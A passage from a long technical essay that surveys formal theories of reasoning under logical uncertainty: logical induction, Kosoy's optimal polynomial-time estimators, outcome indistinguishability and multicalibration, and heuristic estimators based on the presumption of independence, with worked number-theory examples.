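If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its price has a limit strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price tended to 0. A trader could buy one share when the price fell to 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on, spending no more than $1 in total. Since the axioms never refute the sentence, there are always plausible worlds in which it is true and every share is worth $1. The trader might never collect any money, but its possible gains would grow without bound.

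### Learning a pattern before the proofs arrive

The main attraction of logical induction is that its prices can become accurate long before the proofs appear. Reaching the right answer in the limit is easy, since a program could give every sentence a price of 0 until it found a proof and then change the price to 1.

If a fast program can write out an endless sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, however long its proof is. Even if the nth theorem's proof only appears on day 2<sup>n</sup>, for large enough n the price is close to 1 long before then. The argument uses a trader like the one that bet on pi. It buys a share when the price is below, say, 0.95, waits for the theorem to be proved, collects its profit and starts again.

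Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms can't prove this for all inputs at once. For any single input n, running the program to the end proves that the output is 0, 1 or 2, and the market learns to price this claim near 1 by day n. The prices of the three separate claims, that the output is 0, 1 or 2 respectively, also come to add up to about 1, even if the market can't tell which claim is true. Any trader that notices a discrepancy can profit from it, and its bets push the sum back toward 1. In Christiano's training game, by contrast, a challenger has to look for such inconsistencies.

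None of these theorems gives a date by which the market will have learned a pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no general rule for calculating such dates can exist. Suppose a program could name, for any sentence and any ε, a day after which the price stays above 1 − ε if the sentence is provable. Someone could then find out whether any sentence is provable by running two searches at once:

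- one looks for a proof of the sentence
- the other looks for an ε and a later day on which the price is still 1 − ε or less

If the sentence is provable, the search for a proof succeeds. If it isn't, its price has a limit below 1, so the search through the prices succeeds. Together, the two searches would decide which sentences Peano arithmetic proves, and no program can do that.

The result applies to every logical inductor, so a better algorithm would not avoid it. It does not rule out useful bounds for particular kinds of sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues expect some trade-off between running time and learning speed, but leave its size as an open question.

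### Programs that never stop

Developers can't label a program that runs forever if nobody can prove that it does, but a logical inductor still learns something about such programs. Suppose a fast program writes out an endless sequence of other programs:

| Programs in the sequence | What happens to the prices |
|---|---|
| All of them halt | The price of "program n halts" on day n tends to 1 |
| None halts, and the axioms prove this for each one | The price of "program n halts" on day n tends to 0 |
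| None halts, but the axioms can't prove this for any of them | The price of "program n halts within f(n) steps" on day n tends to 0, for any computable function f |

In the last case, the price of "program n ever halts" has a limit above 0 for each program, so the prices never entirely rule out halting. But for any computable time limit, the market learns to put a low price on the program halting within it.

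For any computable function f, the market also learns to give a price near 1 to the claim that no proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic has f(n) symbols or fewer. But if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the price of the claim that it is consistent has a limit below 1, because the axioms can't prove it.

### Prices for sentences about prices

A market for arithmetic also sets prices for sentences about its own prices, because arithmetic can describe what a program computes. These prices become accurate too. For example, if a fast program can write out a sequence of sentences, the market can price the claim that the nth sentence has a price between 0.6 and 0.8 on day n. On that day, the claim's price is close to 1 if the sentence's price is inside the range by more than a small margin, and close to 0 if it is outside by more than that margin. As n grows, the margin shrinks to zero, and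 so does the gap between the claim's price and 1 or 0.

Self-referring sentences don't disrupt this. If the nth sentence states that its own price on day n is below 0.8, that price tends to 0.8 as n grows. If the price were clearly lower, the sentence would be true and traders would buy it. If it were clearly higher, the sentence would be false and they would sell. Eventually the price is so close to 0.8 that no fast trader can reliably tell whether it will be above or below.

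Today's price for a sentence also comes to match the market's current expected value for that sentence's price on a later day. For example, the price does not stay at 0.3 while the expected price after more calculation is 0.7. Roughly, today's price for a sentence, conditional on its later price being above 0.95, is at least 0.95.

### What the reviewers doubted

Earlier work at MIRI approached self-trust through proofs. Software by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar lets a theorem prover reason about its own proofs, which might one day help a program check a new version of itself before installing it. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes three reviews of their paper, and some reviewers doubted that the work would matter for AI safety.

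The external reviewer called the work an important milestone and recommended supporting a follow-up, but noted that nobody had yet tried the method on a program that updates itself. The two internal reviewers had doubts about MIRI's direction. One thought that problems with self-reference would probably not trouble a reasoner that used probabilities and judged its own reliability from evidence, as people do. The other expected AI systems to rely mainly on heuristics instead of proving theorems.

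These are not objections to logical induction, and the point about probabilities counts in its favour, because a logical inductor learns to trust its later prices without having to prove that they will be right. But the reviewer who made that point also thought developers would probably have to train systems to reason well and learn from experience how reliable they are. If so, logical induction may have little practical use even though its theorems are correct.

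### Whether the traders only move the question

Jessica Taylor, who argued that training a network only relocates the question of how to reason about mathematics, co-wrote *Logical Induction*. Her argument seems to apply to that paper's algorithm too. The price of a conjecture depends on a huge number of trading programs, which the algorithm finds by listing every possible program. Nobody designed these programs to judge conjectures or knows how the successful ones do it. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged in a shorter account that how their algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent".

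The best reply is that the criterion holds whatever the traders do. The arguments about pi, convergence and provable patterns don't depend on how the successful traders work. They show only that a certain kind of mistake would let some fast trader make unlimited gains, which the algorithm prevents. People can therefore know that the market will learn a pattern without knowing which trader will exploit it. A network's low log score on test statements doesn't guarantee that it will predict later statements well.

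David Corfield raised a related objection in the comments on Yuan's post. He wanted to know what kinds of evidence, such as an analogy with a proved result, give mathematicians good reason to believe a conjecture. He thought the algorithm had little to offer on this because it can't direct its effort towards a chosen question. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another co-author of the paper, replied that if mathematicians have some procedure for making accurate guesses, a fast program could presumably follow it and trade on the results. The market's prices would then have to become at least as accurate as the guesses. Mike Shulman, another commenter, doubted that many analogies could be turned into precise sequences of matching statements. Yuan thought that how mathematicians use analogy was probably a question for cognitive science.

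Benson-Tilsen's reply also applies to trained networks. A network that judges sentences quickly could be one of the traders, and the market would eventually have to match any lasting advantage it had. But anyone who wanted to know why a conjecture had a price of 0.7 would still have to work out what the network had learned.

Logical induction explains why a certain kind of reasoner must do well in the long run, but not why a particular probability is right. On the same day, one logical inductor can assign a conjecture a probability of 0.2 and another can assign it 0.9. If the axioms don't settle the conjecture, the two probabilities can differ even in the limit.

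### From probabilities to decisions

A logical inductor also doesn't choose actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, develops a related theory for an agent that does. The agent faces an endless series of choices, such as whether to accept a bet on a remote digit of pi. Each hypothesis it considers recommends an option and specifies the reward to expect. Roughly, the agent is rational if it tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows those whose recommendations yield at least the specified reward. Such agents learn to value a pseudorandom bet at its average payoff, much as a logical inductor learns the frequency of 7s.

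In *Math for AI Safety*, an invitation to mathematicians, Levine (2026) suggests using logical induction when programs have to decide whether to cooperate. The programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each program can read the other's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it.

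Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each first searches for a proof about the other. Peano arithmetic can prove that if their mutual cooperation is provable, both programs will find a proof and cooperate. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, whenever Peano arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S. Peano arithmetic therefore proves that the two programs cooperate, and they do so when they find the proof.

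FairBot can only find a proof or fail to find one. Levine points out that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need a degree of confidence before any proof is available, and a logical inductor's price for "the opponent cooperates" could provide it. He does not give a rule for turning that price into a choice, and his open problem on this topic concerns the length of proofs. The criterion also gives no guarantee about a single meeting, since a market can badly misprice any one sentence on the day the agent has to choose.

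## The best prediction possible in limited computing time

Logical induction leaves open which predictions are best when the predictor has no more computing time than the traders. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, addresses this question by comparing a predictor with all others that have the same time limit. Of the formal theories, hers is closest to the goal of training a neural network, because she also judges a predictor by its average error over a distribution of questions.

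Her opening example is a bet about the number plate of a passing car, 7614829. A friend offers odds of 10 to 1 that the number is composite. Mental arithmetic shows that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it, so the chance that it is prime is about 3.75/ln(7614829), or 0.24. The bet is worth taking if that chance is above 1/11. It loses, because the number is 271 × 28,099, but accepting it was reasonable for someone with a few seconds to think.

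Kosoy concedes in a footnote that her theory can't handle this example as it stands. A polynomial-time algorithm can recognise primes, so an estimator with that much time has to output 0 or 1. An estimator would be uncertain about primes only under a tighter limit on computing.

### Comparing a predictor with its rivals

A problem in this theory has two parts. One is a function f that gives the answer to each question, for example 1 if a number is squarefree and 0 if it isn't. The other is a probability distribution over questions for each size k, such as all k-digit numbers with equal probability. An estimator is a program P that reads a question and returns a number, in time bounded by a fixed power of k. It is optimal if every rival program Q with the same kind of time limit satisfies

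E[(P − f)²] ≤ E[(Q − f)²] + ε(k).

Here E is the average over questions of size k, and ε(k) is an allowance that shrinks as k grows. In the strictest version, it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k. The allowance is necessary because a rival can always store the answers for finitely many sizes.

Under squared error, as under the log score, a predictor gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. Kosoy chose squared error because it also works for functions with values other than 0 and 1. One drawback is that an optimal estimator may occasionally give a false statement an estimate of exactly 1, for which the log penalty would be infinite.

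### Errors that no efficient test can detect

An equivalent condition, which is easier to work with, is that E[(f − P)S] is close to zero for every efficient program S that takes a question and its estimate and returns a number between −1 and 1. The output of S acts as a guess about whether the estimate is too low or too high, so the condition means that no efficient program can detect a pattern in the errors.

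Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, give a short proof that a correlated test can always improve the estimate. Suppose E[(f − P)S] = β, and replace P with P + βS. The new squared error is

E[(f − P − βS)²] = E[(f − P)²] − 2β² + β²E[S²].

Since S² is at most 1, the error falls by at least β². Computing the new estimate takes only the time for P and S together, so it is an efficient rival. If P is optimal up to ε, then β² ≤ ε and the correlation is at most √ε. (The improved program has to know β, which may change with k. Kosoy therefore allows programs a few bits of extra information for each size.)

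For the other direction, take any rival Q and expand its squared error:

E[(Q − f)²] = E[(Q − P)²] + 2E[(Q − P)(P − f)] + E[(P − f)²].

The difference Q − P is an efficient test, so the middle term is close to zero. The first term is never negative, so Q can't do noticeably better than P.

Squarefree numbers illustrate the correction. Suppose a predictor gives every number a probability of 0.608, the share of all numbers that are squarefree. Its squared error is 0.238. Let S be 1 for odd numbers and −1 for even ones. The correlation is about 0.203, and adding 0.203S gives 0.811 for odd numbers and 0.405 for even ones, which are the correct probabilities for someone who knows only whether the number is even. The squared error falls to 0.197.

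### A bit that is hard to guess

Proving that an estimate is optimal requires showing that no efficient program can beat it. Cryptography supplies examples, assuming that one-way functions exist. A one-way function F is easy to compute but hard to invert, which means that an efficient program given F(x) has a vanishing chance of finding an input that produces F(x). Suppose F also never gives two inputs the same output.

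Someone draws two random strings of k bits, x and y, and publishes F(x) and y. A program must then guess whether x and y both have a 1 in an odd number of positions. For x = 1011 and y = 0110, both have a 1 only in the third position, so the answer is yes. F(x) determines x, so F(x) and y together determine the answer. But Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved that if F is one-way, no efficient program can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time.

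Kosoy shows that the constant 1/2 is therefore an optimal estimator. Always answering 1/2 gives a squared error of 0.25. Suppose another efficient estimator had an error of 0.24. A program could guess "yes" with probability equal to that estimator's output. It would be wrong with probability at most √0.24, or about 0.49, and so right at least 51% of the time, which the theorem rules out for large k. The constant 1/2 is also a natural candidate for estimating the probability that the Möbius function is positive at a squarefree number, though nobody has a comparable proof for that case.

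Combining such bits gives other probabilities. If the question is whether the hidden bits in two independent puzzles of this kind are both 1, the optimal estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If the question is whether at least one bit is 1, the estimate is 3/4. Kosoy proves a general version of the product rule for answers that are independent relative to what an efficient program can compute.

Now let each question begin with "and" or "or", with equal chances, to show which kind of question it is. An estimator that ignores this word should always answer 1/2, with a squared error of 0.25. The test that returns 1 for "or" and −1 for "and" has a correlation of 0.25 with its errors. Correcting for this correlation changes the answers to 3/4 for "or" and 1/4 for "and", which lowers the squared error to 0.1875. The estimator has then used the easily computed bias, and no efficient program can remove the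 remaining uncertainty.

### How the estimates behave like probabilities

Several laws of probability follow, each up to an error that shrinks with k:

- **Addition.** If two statements can't both be true, the sum of their optimal estimates is an optimal estimate that one or the other is true.
- **Calibration.** Among questions with estimates between a and b, the share of true answers lies between a and b, give or take √(ε/α), where α is the fraction of questions in that range. With ε = 0.0001, the margin is 0.02 if a quarter of the questions are in the range and 0.1 if only 1% are.
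- **Conditional probability.** Dividing the estimate for "A and B" by the estimate for B gives an optimal estimate of A on the questions where B is true. The error grows in proportion to how rare B is.

The estimates are also essentially unique. Suppose P and Q are both optimal for the same problem. The errors P − f and Q − f are each uncorrelated with the test P − Q. Subtracting one correlation from the other leaves E[(P − Q)²], so this must be close to zero. Like two logical inductors, two optimal estimators can disagree badly about one question, but not about a substantial share of questions of a given large size.

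Kosoy also proves that any two optimal conditional estimators nearly agree when the condition is false, provided it is hard enough to rule out. In the puzzle with two hidden bits, the probability that both are 1, given that the first is 1, is (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2. That remains the answer for puzzles where the first bit is 0, because no efficient program can tell which puzzles those are. This result partly answers the problem of how a chess program can reason about moving its queen when it won't. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the work, the method applies only while the reasoner lacks the resources to determine that the condition is false. It therefore doesn't help a program that can quickly prove it won't move its queen.

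### Where optimal estimators exist

Kosoy proves that every problem has an optimal estimator if the program may use advice, a short string that depends on the size of the question and the time budget but not on the question itself. The proof uses as advice whichever short program has the lowest average error within that budget. Finding that program may take an enormous computation, or may be impossible for any program. When the advice is computable, Kosoy compares it to slow preparation that makes later answers fast. A network's weights are similar to this advice, since training takes far longer than answering one question.

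A more constructive theorem covers problems where some efficient program can generate random questions together with their answers, or at least unbiased estimates of them. Kosoy likens this to an exam whose examiner knows the answers although the candidates can't find them. The puzzles above qualify, because whoever draws x can work out the hidden bit. The estimator then does the following:

1. It generates a set of questions with answers.
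2. It runs every program up to a certain length on those questions, stopping each one after k steps, where k is now the time budget.
3. It picks the program with the lowest total squared error.
4. It runs that program on the new question.

This is supervised training that searches exhaustively through programs instead of making small adjustments to weights, and unlike with ordinary training, there is a proof that the result is optimal. But the maximum program length grows only with the logarithm of k. With a budget of a million steps, the programs have at most 19 bits, which is less than three characters of ordinary text.

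Both theorems also use a loose sense of "optimal". A predictor counts as optimal even if its excess error shrinks only like 1/log k. At that rate, going from a million steps to a trillion only halves the excess.

Without advice, some problems have no optimal estimator. Suppose all questions of the same size have the same answer. For each size, either the program that always answers 0 or the one that always answers 1 makes no errors. An optimal estimator must do about as well as each of them, so for large sizes it has to find the answer. If no efficient program can do that, no optimal estimator exists.

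Suppose the only question of size n is whether the 10<sup>n</sup>th digit of pi is a 7. By the same argument, an estimate of 1/10 is never optimal, although a logical inductor's price does tend to 1/10 if the digits are pseudorandom. The results differ because Kosoy's definition averages only over questions of the same size, whereas a trader's profits accumulate over questions of all sizes. Her theory gives 1/10 only if each size has many questions, for example about a random position among the first 10<sup>n</sup> digits, and the digits are unpredictable to every efficient program.

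### Telling real answers from simulated ones

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, reached a similar condition from a problem in medicine and law. A program may give a patient a 70% chance of surviving for five years, but the patient will either survive or not, and nobody can rerun the five years to see how often the patient survives. Dwork and colleagues therefore ask whether an auditor could tell real outcomes from ones simulated using the program's predictions. The auditor sees a patient's file with either the real outcome or the result of tossing a coin weighted by the prediction. The program passes if no auditor in a chosen class says "real" noticeably more often in one case than in the other.

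The definition doesn't depend on whether nature is random. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient observer can tell the two halves apart. Predicting 1/2 for every patient then satisfies the definition, just as it does for the hidden bit.

Let A(i, 1) be 1 if the auditor outputs "real" when shown patient i with the outcome "survived", and 0 otherwise, and define A(i, 0) in the same way for the outcome "died". The auditor's advantage is E[(f − P)(A(i, 1) − A(i, 0))]. Since A(i, 1) − A(i, 0) lies between −1 and 1, this is Kosoy's correlation with that difference as the test. The main difference is that Dwork and colleagues fix a limited class of auditors in advance and allow the predictor to be larger than any of them.

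When the auditor also sees the prediction, the condition is closely equivalent to multicalibration, which requires calibration overall and within every group in a large collection. The forecaster who gave each of the ten odd numbers from 1,001 to 1,019 a 0.3 chance of being prime was perfectly calibrated overall. But none of the multiples of 3 or 5 among them was prime, so the forecaster fails multicalibration if the collection includes that group.

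Fixing the auditors in advance makes a learning algorithm possible. The algorithm starts with any predictor, searches for an auditor with an advantage above ε, corrects the predictor as in the derivation above, and repeats. Each correction lowers the squared error by at least ε², so with ε = 0.05 it makes at most 400 corrections. The final predictor therefore combines at most 400 auditors, however complicated the truth is.

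Auditors who can see more are harder to satisfy. In this table, s is the size of the auditors.

| What the auditor can use | Size of predictor that is always enough |
|---|---|
| The question and the outcome | A constant times s/ε² |
| The prediction for that question as well | A constant times s/ε² |
| Predictions for q questions of its choice | s times q to a power proportional to 1/ε² |
| The predictor's code | A power of the question's length, with an exponent that grows exponentially in 1/ε² |

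The third row resembles Christiano's challenger, which compares a predictor's answers to related sentences. Dwork and colleagues show that the rapid growth in that row is probably unavoidable. An auditor can use the predictor's answers to easier questions to check its answers to slightly harder ones. By repeating this with harder and harder questions, a quick auditor can verify answers that it could never have computed alone. Under a standard assumption about how hard it is to count certain patterns in networks, passing such checks is almost as hard as computing the truth for some problems.

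### What a trained network would have to achieve

Under Kosoy's condition, a predictor is right for its resources if no efficient program can find a pattern in its errors. This sets a limit on computing, which a loss function does not, and it doesn't depend on one network's architecture. The condition therefore answers the complaint that training leaves the right probability undefined.

Błasiok and colleagues show that minimising an ordinary loss nearly meets a version of this standard. Suppose a test that a network of k units can compute has a correlation β with the errors of a network of n units. A network of n + k + 2 units can add a correction based on the test, so its loss can be lower by β². But the lowest possible loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises with size, so it can't keep falling by large steps. For tests of 1,000 units, the best network's errors can have a correlation above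 0.1 with some test at no more than 100,200 sizes, which is about 1% of the sizes up to 10 million.

The theorem concerns the network with the lowest loss among networks of its size, not the one that training finds. It assumes unlimited data and computing, and Błasiok and colleagues say that it does not apply to particular training methods such as gradient descent. They also knew of no experiments that measured multicalibration in large networks trained on massive datasets.

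Training can stop far short of the best efficient prediction. Lowry-Duda's squarefree network stalled at about 70% accuracy, but an efficient program could reconstruct each number from its remainders, check it for small square factors, and be right more than 99.9% of the time. A developer who looked only at the training curve could easily have concluded that no better prediction was possible.

In that case people know a better method, but when they don't know one, they can't tell whether a network has reached the optimum. If any test correlates with the network's errors, it hasn't, but a network that passes a million tests could still fail the next one. Kosoy expects explicit optimal estimators to be hard to construct because each needs a proof that no efficient program can do better. Even the claim that 1/2 is the best estimate for the hidden bit depends on the unproved assumption that one-way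 functions exist.

Developers can also run the tests only on statements that have already been settled, because the tests require known answers. Kosoy does prove some protection against distribution shift. If the programs have enough advice, an optimal estimator stays optimal when an efficient rule gives some questions more weight. For a recognisable kind of question that makes up 1% of the original distribution, the excess error may be 100 times larger. The guarantee doesn't cover kinds of question that never appear in the distribution.

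Kosoy doubts that a sentence such as "there are no odd perfect numbers" has a meaningful probability, because a bet on it might never be resolved. *Questions of reasoning under logical uncertainty* gives a formula for assigning such sentences a probability using proofs of limited length. It estimates the chance that the sentence has a proof of at most k symbols and the chance that its negation does, then divides the first by the sum of the two. If the chances are 0.03 and 0.01, the sentence gets a probability of 0.75. As k grows, the result tends to 1 for a provable sentence and 0 for a refutable one. For any fixed k, though, it measures how often sentences are provable among those with a short proof or refutation, which training on settled statements already measures.

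Like the log score, the formula doesn't determine which family of sentences a conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis belongs in. Putting the conjecture in a family of its own doesn't help, because either the very short program that prints 0 or the one that prints 1 then has no error, and the only optimal estimate is the conjecture's actual truth value.

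## Estimates that follow from stated arguments

Mathematicians who believe an unproved conjecture can usually explain why. For the twin prime conjecture, they use an argument to predict how many twin primes there should be. The argument is not a proof because it assumes that certain facts about primes are unrelated, and someone may later find a connection. A theory that judges estimators only by their average error would instead require mathematicians to choose a family of similar conjectures and count how many turned out to be true.

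Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, asked whether this kind of reasoning could have exact rules, as proof does. They started from what they call the presumption of independence, a rule that mathematicians have long used informally and that Terence Tao described in 2012. The rule is that if we have estimates of P(A) and P(B) but know of no connection between A and B, we should estimate P(A and B) as P(A) × P(B), and revise it if someone points out a connection.

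### Counting twin primes

About 1 in ln N of the numbers up to N are prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, a random x up to N would start a twin prime pair with probability 1/(ln N)², so there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs. For N = 1,000,000, this predicts 5,239 pairs.

But the two events are connected through small primes. If x is odd, x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 has the opposite effect. If it were independent for x and x + 2, the probability that neither is divisible by 3 would be 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The actual probability is 1/3, or three-quarters of 4/9, because x must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The same calculation gives factors of 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7. Multiplying the factors for all primes, including the 2 for evenness, gives about 1.32.

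Primes are also more common among smaller numbers, which matters at this size. Using 1/ln x for each x, instead of 1/ln N throughout, raises the estimate again.

| Step | Twin prime pairs below 1,000,000 |
|---|---|
| Presume independence | 5,239 |
| Correct for divisibility by small primes | 6,917 |
| Use the density of primes near each number | 8,248 |
| Actual count | 8,169 |

The final estimate is about 1% too high. If pairs occurred at random with these probabilities, the count would typically vary by about 90, so a difference of 79 is no reason to suspect another connection.

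The predicted number of pairs grows without limit as N grows. If we also assume that different pairs are independent, the twin prime conjecture has probability 1. The conjecture still isn't certain, because the same reasoning gives probability 1 to the false claim that p and p + 1 are both prime for infinitely many p. One of any two consecutive numbers is even, and 2 is the only even prime.

Christiano and colleagues distinguish chance variation from the risk that an estimate will be revised. Between 10,000 and 10,100, the simple estimate is about one pair of twin primes, but finding none or several would not be surprising. The probabilities account for this variation, but not for the possibility that someone will notice a connection that changes the estimate itself.

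### How far new arguments can move an estimate

Fermat's last theorem gives examples of both small and large revisions. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. If sums of two nth powers are themselves nth powers only by chance, the expected number of solutions for each a, with b no larger than a, is roughly proportional to 1/a<sup>n−2</sup>. The sum over all a is infinite for n = 2 and 3 but finite for larger n. The estimated probability of at least one solution is then 1 for n = 2 and 3, 2.8% for n = 4, and 0.14% for n = 5.

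Christiano and colleagues revised the estimate for n = 4 as follows:

- A check of a = 6 finds no solution, which lowers the probability to 2.3%.
- Multiplying a solution by a constant gives another solution, so only solutions without a common factor should count separately. This lowers it to 1.4%.
- Fourth powers are more closely spaced near the bottom of each range, which raises it to 1.7%.
- Fourth powers leave a remainder of only 0 or 1 when divided by 5, which raises it to 2.2%.

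Checking more small cases soon reduces the probability of a solution for any n above 3 to about 0.01%.

The original estimate is wrong for n = 3. It predicts about three solutions with a and b up to a million, but there are none, which the estimate gives a probability of about 5%. The estimate fails because a formula turns any solution into a larger one. A more careful argument shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability of a solution falls from 1 to 0.

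"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" describes such reversals as unusual. In 1769, Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive integers, but the presumption of independence predicts infinitely many, spaced very far apart. Noam Elkies found one in 1988. The smallest is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

The authors also sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn readers not to take the figure too seriously. Without formal rules, nobody can measure how often equally convincing arguments support false conclusions.

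### What a heuristic estimator does

A heuristic estimator is a procedure that takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it that fall short of proof, and returns a best estimate. Like a program that checks proofs, it evaluates arguments that someone else supplies rather than looking for its own. But it always returns a number, while a proof checker can't confirm a statement until it receives a valid proof. An estimator also has to combine arguments that support different estimates.

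Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, give the example of estimating the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no further information, each of the 20 digits should count as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate is 90. Calculating that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and calculating that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. After all 20 calculations, the estimate is the correct total, 78.

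The 2022 paper proposes six rules for an estimator:

- It returns the right value for a plain number such as 7.
- Its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y.
- If someone can prove that X is at least 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change the estimate.
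- Repeating or reordering arguments doesn't change it either.
- If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of the separate estimates.

The rules on irrelevance and independence are informal, because nobody has defined when an argument is irrelevant or when it connects two quantities. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that satisfied all six rules.

Even a simple estimator can break the exact rules, such as one that takes proofs of upper and lower bounds on a quantity and returns the midpoint. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. The estimator gives 1/2 to each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B), for a total of 2. But exactly one of these products equals 1 and the others equal 0, so their sum is always 1.

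Another simple method estimates how often a logical circuit outputs 1 on random inputs by treating the inputs to every gate as independent. For the circuit "(x and y) and (y and z)", it multiplies 1/4 by 1/4 and gets 1/16. The correct answer is 1/8, because both halves use y. A good estimator would correct its estimate after someone pointed out the repeated y. The 2022 paper describes a more elaborate method that tracks whichever correlations are specified in an argument, but it often returns "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

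Under these rules, an argument can make the estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and only A is 1, so their sum is −1. The initial estimate of the sum is 0, and a proof that A = 1 moves it to 1, further from the truth. Someone who chooses arguments to mislead can usually exploit this, much as Demski's selected proofs could drive a belief up and down.

### How this differs from a trained predictor

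If a trained predictor gives a statement a probability of 0.9, the output doesn't show whether that number came from the distribution of primes, a resemblance to known theorems, or a habit of the people who wrote the training examples. A heuristic estimator takes the arguments for its estimate as input, so anyone can remove one and see how much the estimate changes.

Christiano and colleagues accept that a network trained to predict mathematical truth might learn to be a good heuristic estimator. They want to understand what the network would learn, which is close to Taylor's demand for an account of the reasoning itself.

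They make a similar distinction with logical inductors. A logical inductor would not automatically raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture when given the argument above. It would learn to give weight to such arguments only after they had made good predictions elsewhere. They see themselves in the same position, since they trust these arguments partly because of the arguments' record and want to know what makes them work.

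### Errors that an estimator shouldn't foresee

The six rules are not restrictive enough, so in their 2024 paper Christiano and colleagues propose another, that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Similarly, a person who uses probabilities consistently can't expect new evidence to raise an estimate on average, because if they did, they would raise it immediately.

Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set taken from Π. Their condition of iterated estimation is

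G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the square root example, suppose the estimator has to predict, without any calculations, what its estimate will be after it is given the digit for √101. It should predict 90, its current estimate. The new estimate could be anything from 85.5 to 94.5, but the possible changes average out to zero.

A related condition, error orthogonality, requires that the estimator's other estimates not help predict the error either. If the estimate of Y is usually too low when the estimate of X is high, the estimator should have used its estimate of X to raise its estimate of Y.

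Both conditions are hard to use. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by recognising questions about its own future estimates and repeating its current estimate, which would show nothing about how well it handles other questions. The conditions also concern expressions that contain the estimator's own code, so they don't determine its answer to any simple question. They give little help to a researcher who is still looking for an estimator, because that code doesn't exist yet.

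The authors therefore tried replacing the estimator's opinion of its errors with the actual average error over a chosen distribution of problems. An estimate f is accurate with respect to a quantity X if

E[(Y − f)X] = 0,

where the average runs over the distribution. This resembles Kosoy's condition that no efficient test should correlate with the errors, but here a researcher chooses a short list of quantities in advance. If the error does correlate with X, adding a suitable multiple of X improves the estimate, just as adjusting for odd and even numbers improved the squarefree estimate.

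Linear regression always produces an accurate estimate. It combines the quantities on the list using the weights that minimise the average squared error, so adding a multiple of any of them cannot improve the result. The method failed on two test problems, although it had looked like a general way to combine arguments.

### Products of normal variables

Suppose n random variables have a joint normal distribution with averages of 0, and we know the covariance of each pair, which measures how strongly they vary together. The problem is to find the average of their product. For four variables, a theorem from 1918 gives the answer as

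C₁₂C₃₄ + C₁₃C₂₄ + C₁₄C₂₃,

where C₁₂ is the covariance of the first two variables, and so on. Each term is one way of dividing the variables into pairs. For 20 variables there are 654,729,075 ways, and nobody knows an efficient method for adding up the terms in general.

An argument can still supply part of the sum. For example, suppose 20 variables are divided into five groups of four, with pairs allowed only within each group. Each group can be paired in three ways, so multiplying five short sums like the one above covers 3⁵ = 243 pairings of the 20 variables. Another argument might use different groups and cover a different set of pairings.

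An estimator that combines two partial sums has to avoid counting shared pairings twice. Suppose each sum covers 100 pairings and they share 50. If the covariances are independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution, regression gives each partial sum a weight of 2/3, compared with 1 if they shared no pairings.

The weights depend on the number of shared pairings, and Christiano and colleagues proved that finding this number can be extremely hard. They start with a logical formula whose clauses each contain three variables, and construct two sets of pairings from it. One set represents every way of making the variables true or false, and the other represents every way of satisfying the clauses. The pairings that appear in both sets correspond exactly to the formula's solutions, so a fast method for calculating regression weights would also count the solutions of any such formula.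 Computer scientists don't expect such a method to exist.

This rules out exact regression as a general method, but not every other way of combining the sums. The paper conjectures that no efficient method can combine them exactly. It does give an approximate method, which draws pairings at random from one set and checks how many belong to the other. This is fast unless the partial sums are nearly the same, and it can take exponentially long if two enormous sets differ by a single pairing.

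### Permanents

The other test problem is the permanent of a square table of numbers. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. For a 2 × 2 table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. Large tables have too many products to add up, and no efficient exact method is known.

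The presumption of independence leads to three estimates. Treating the choices in different rows as independent gives the row estimate, n!/nⁿ times the product of the row sums. The column estimate does the same with columns. Treating all the row and column choices as independent gives n!/n<sup>2n</sup> times the sum of all the entries raised to the nth power.

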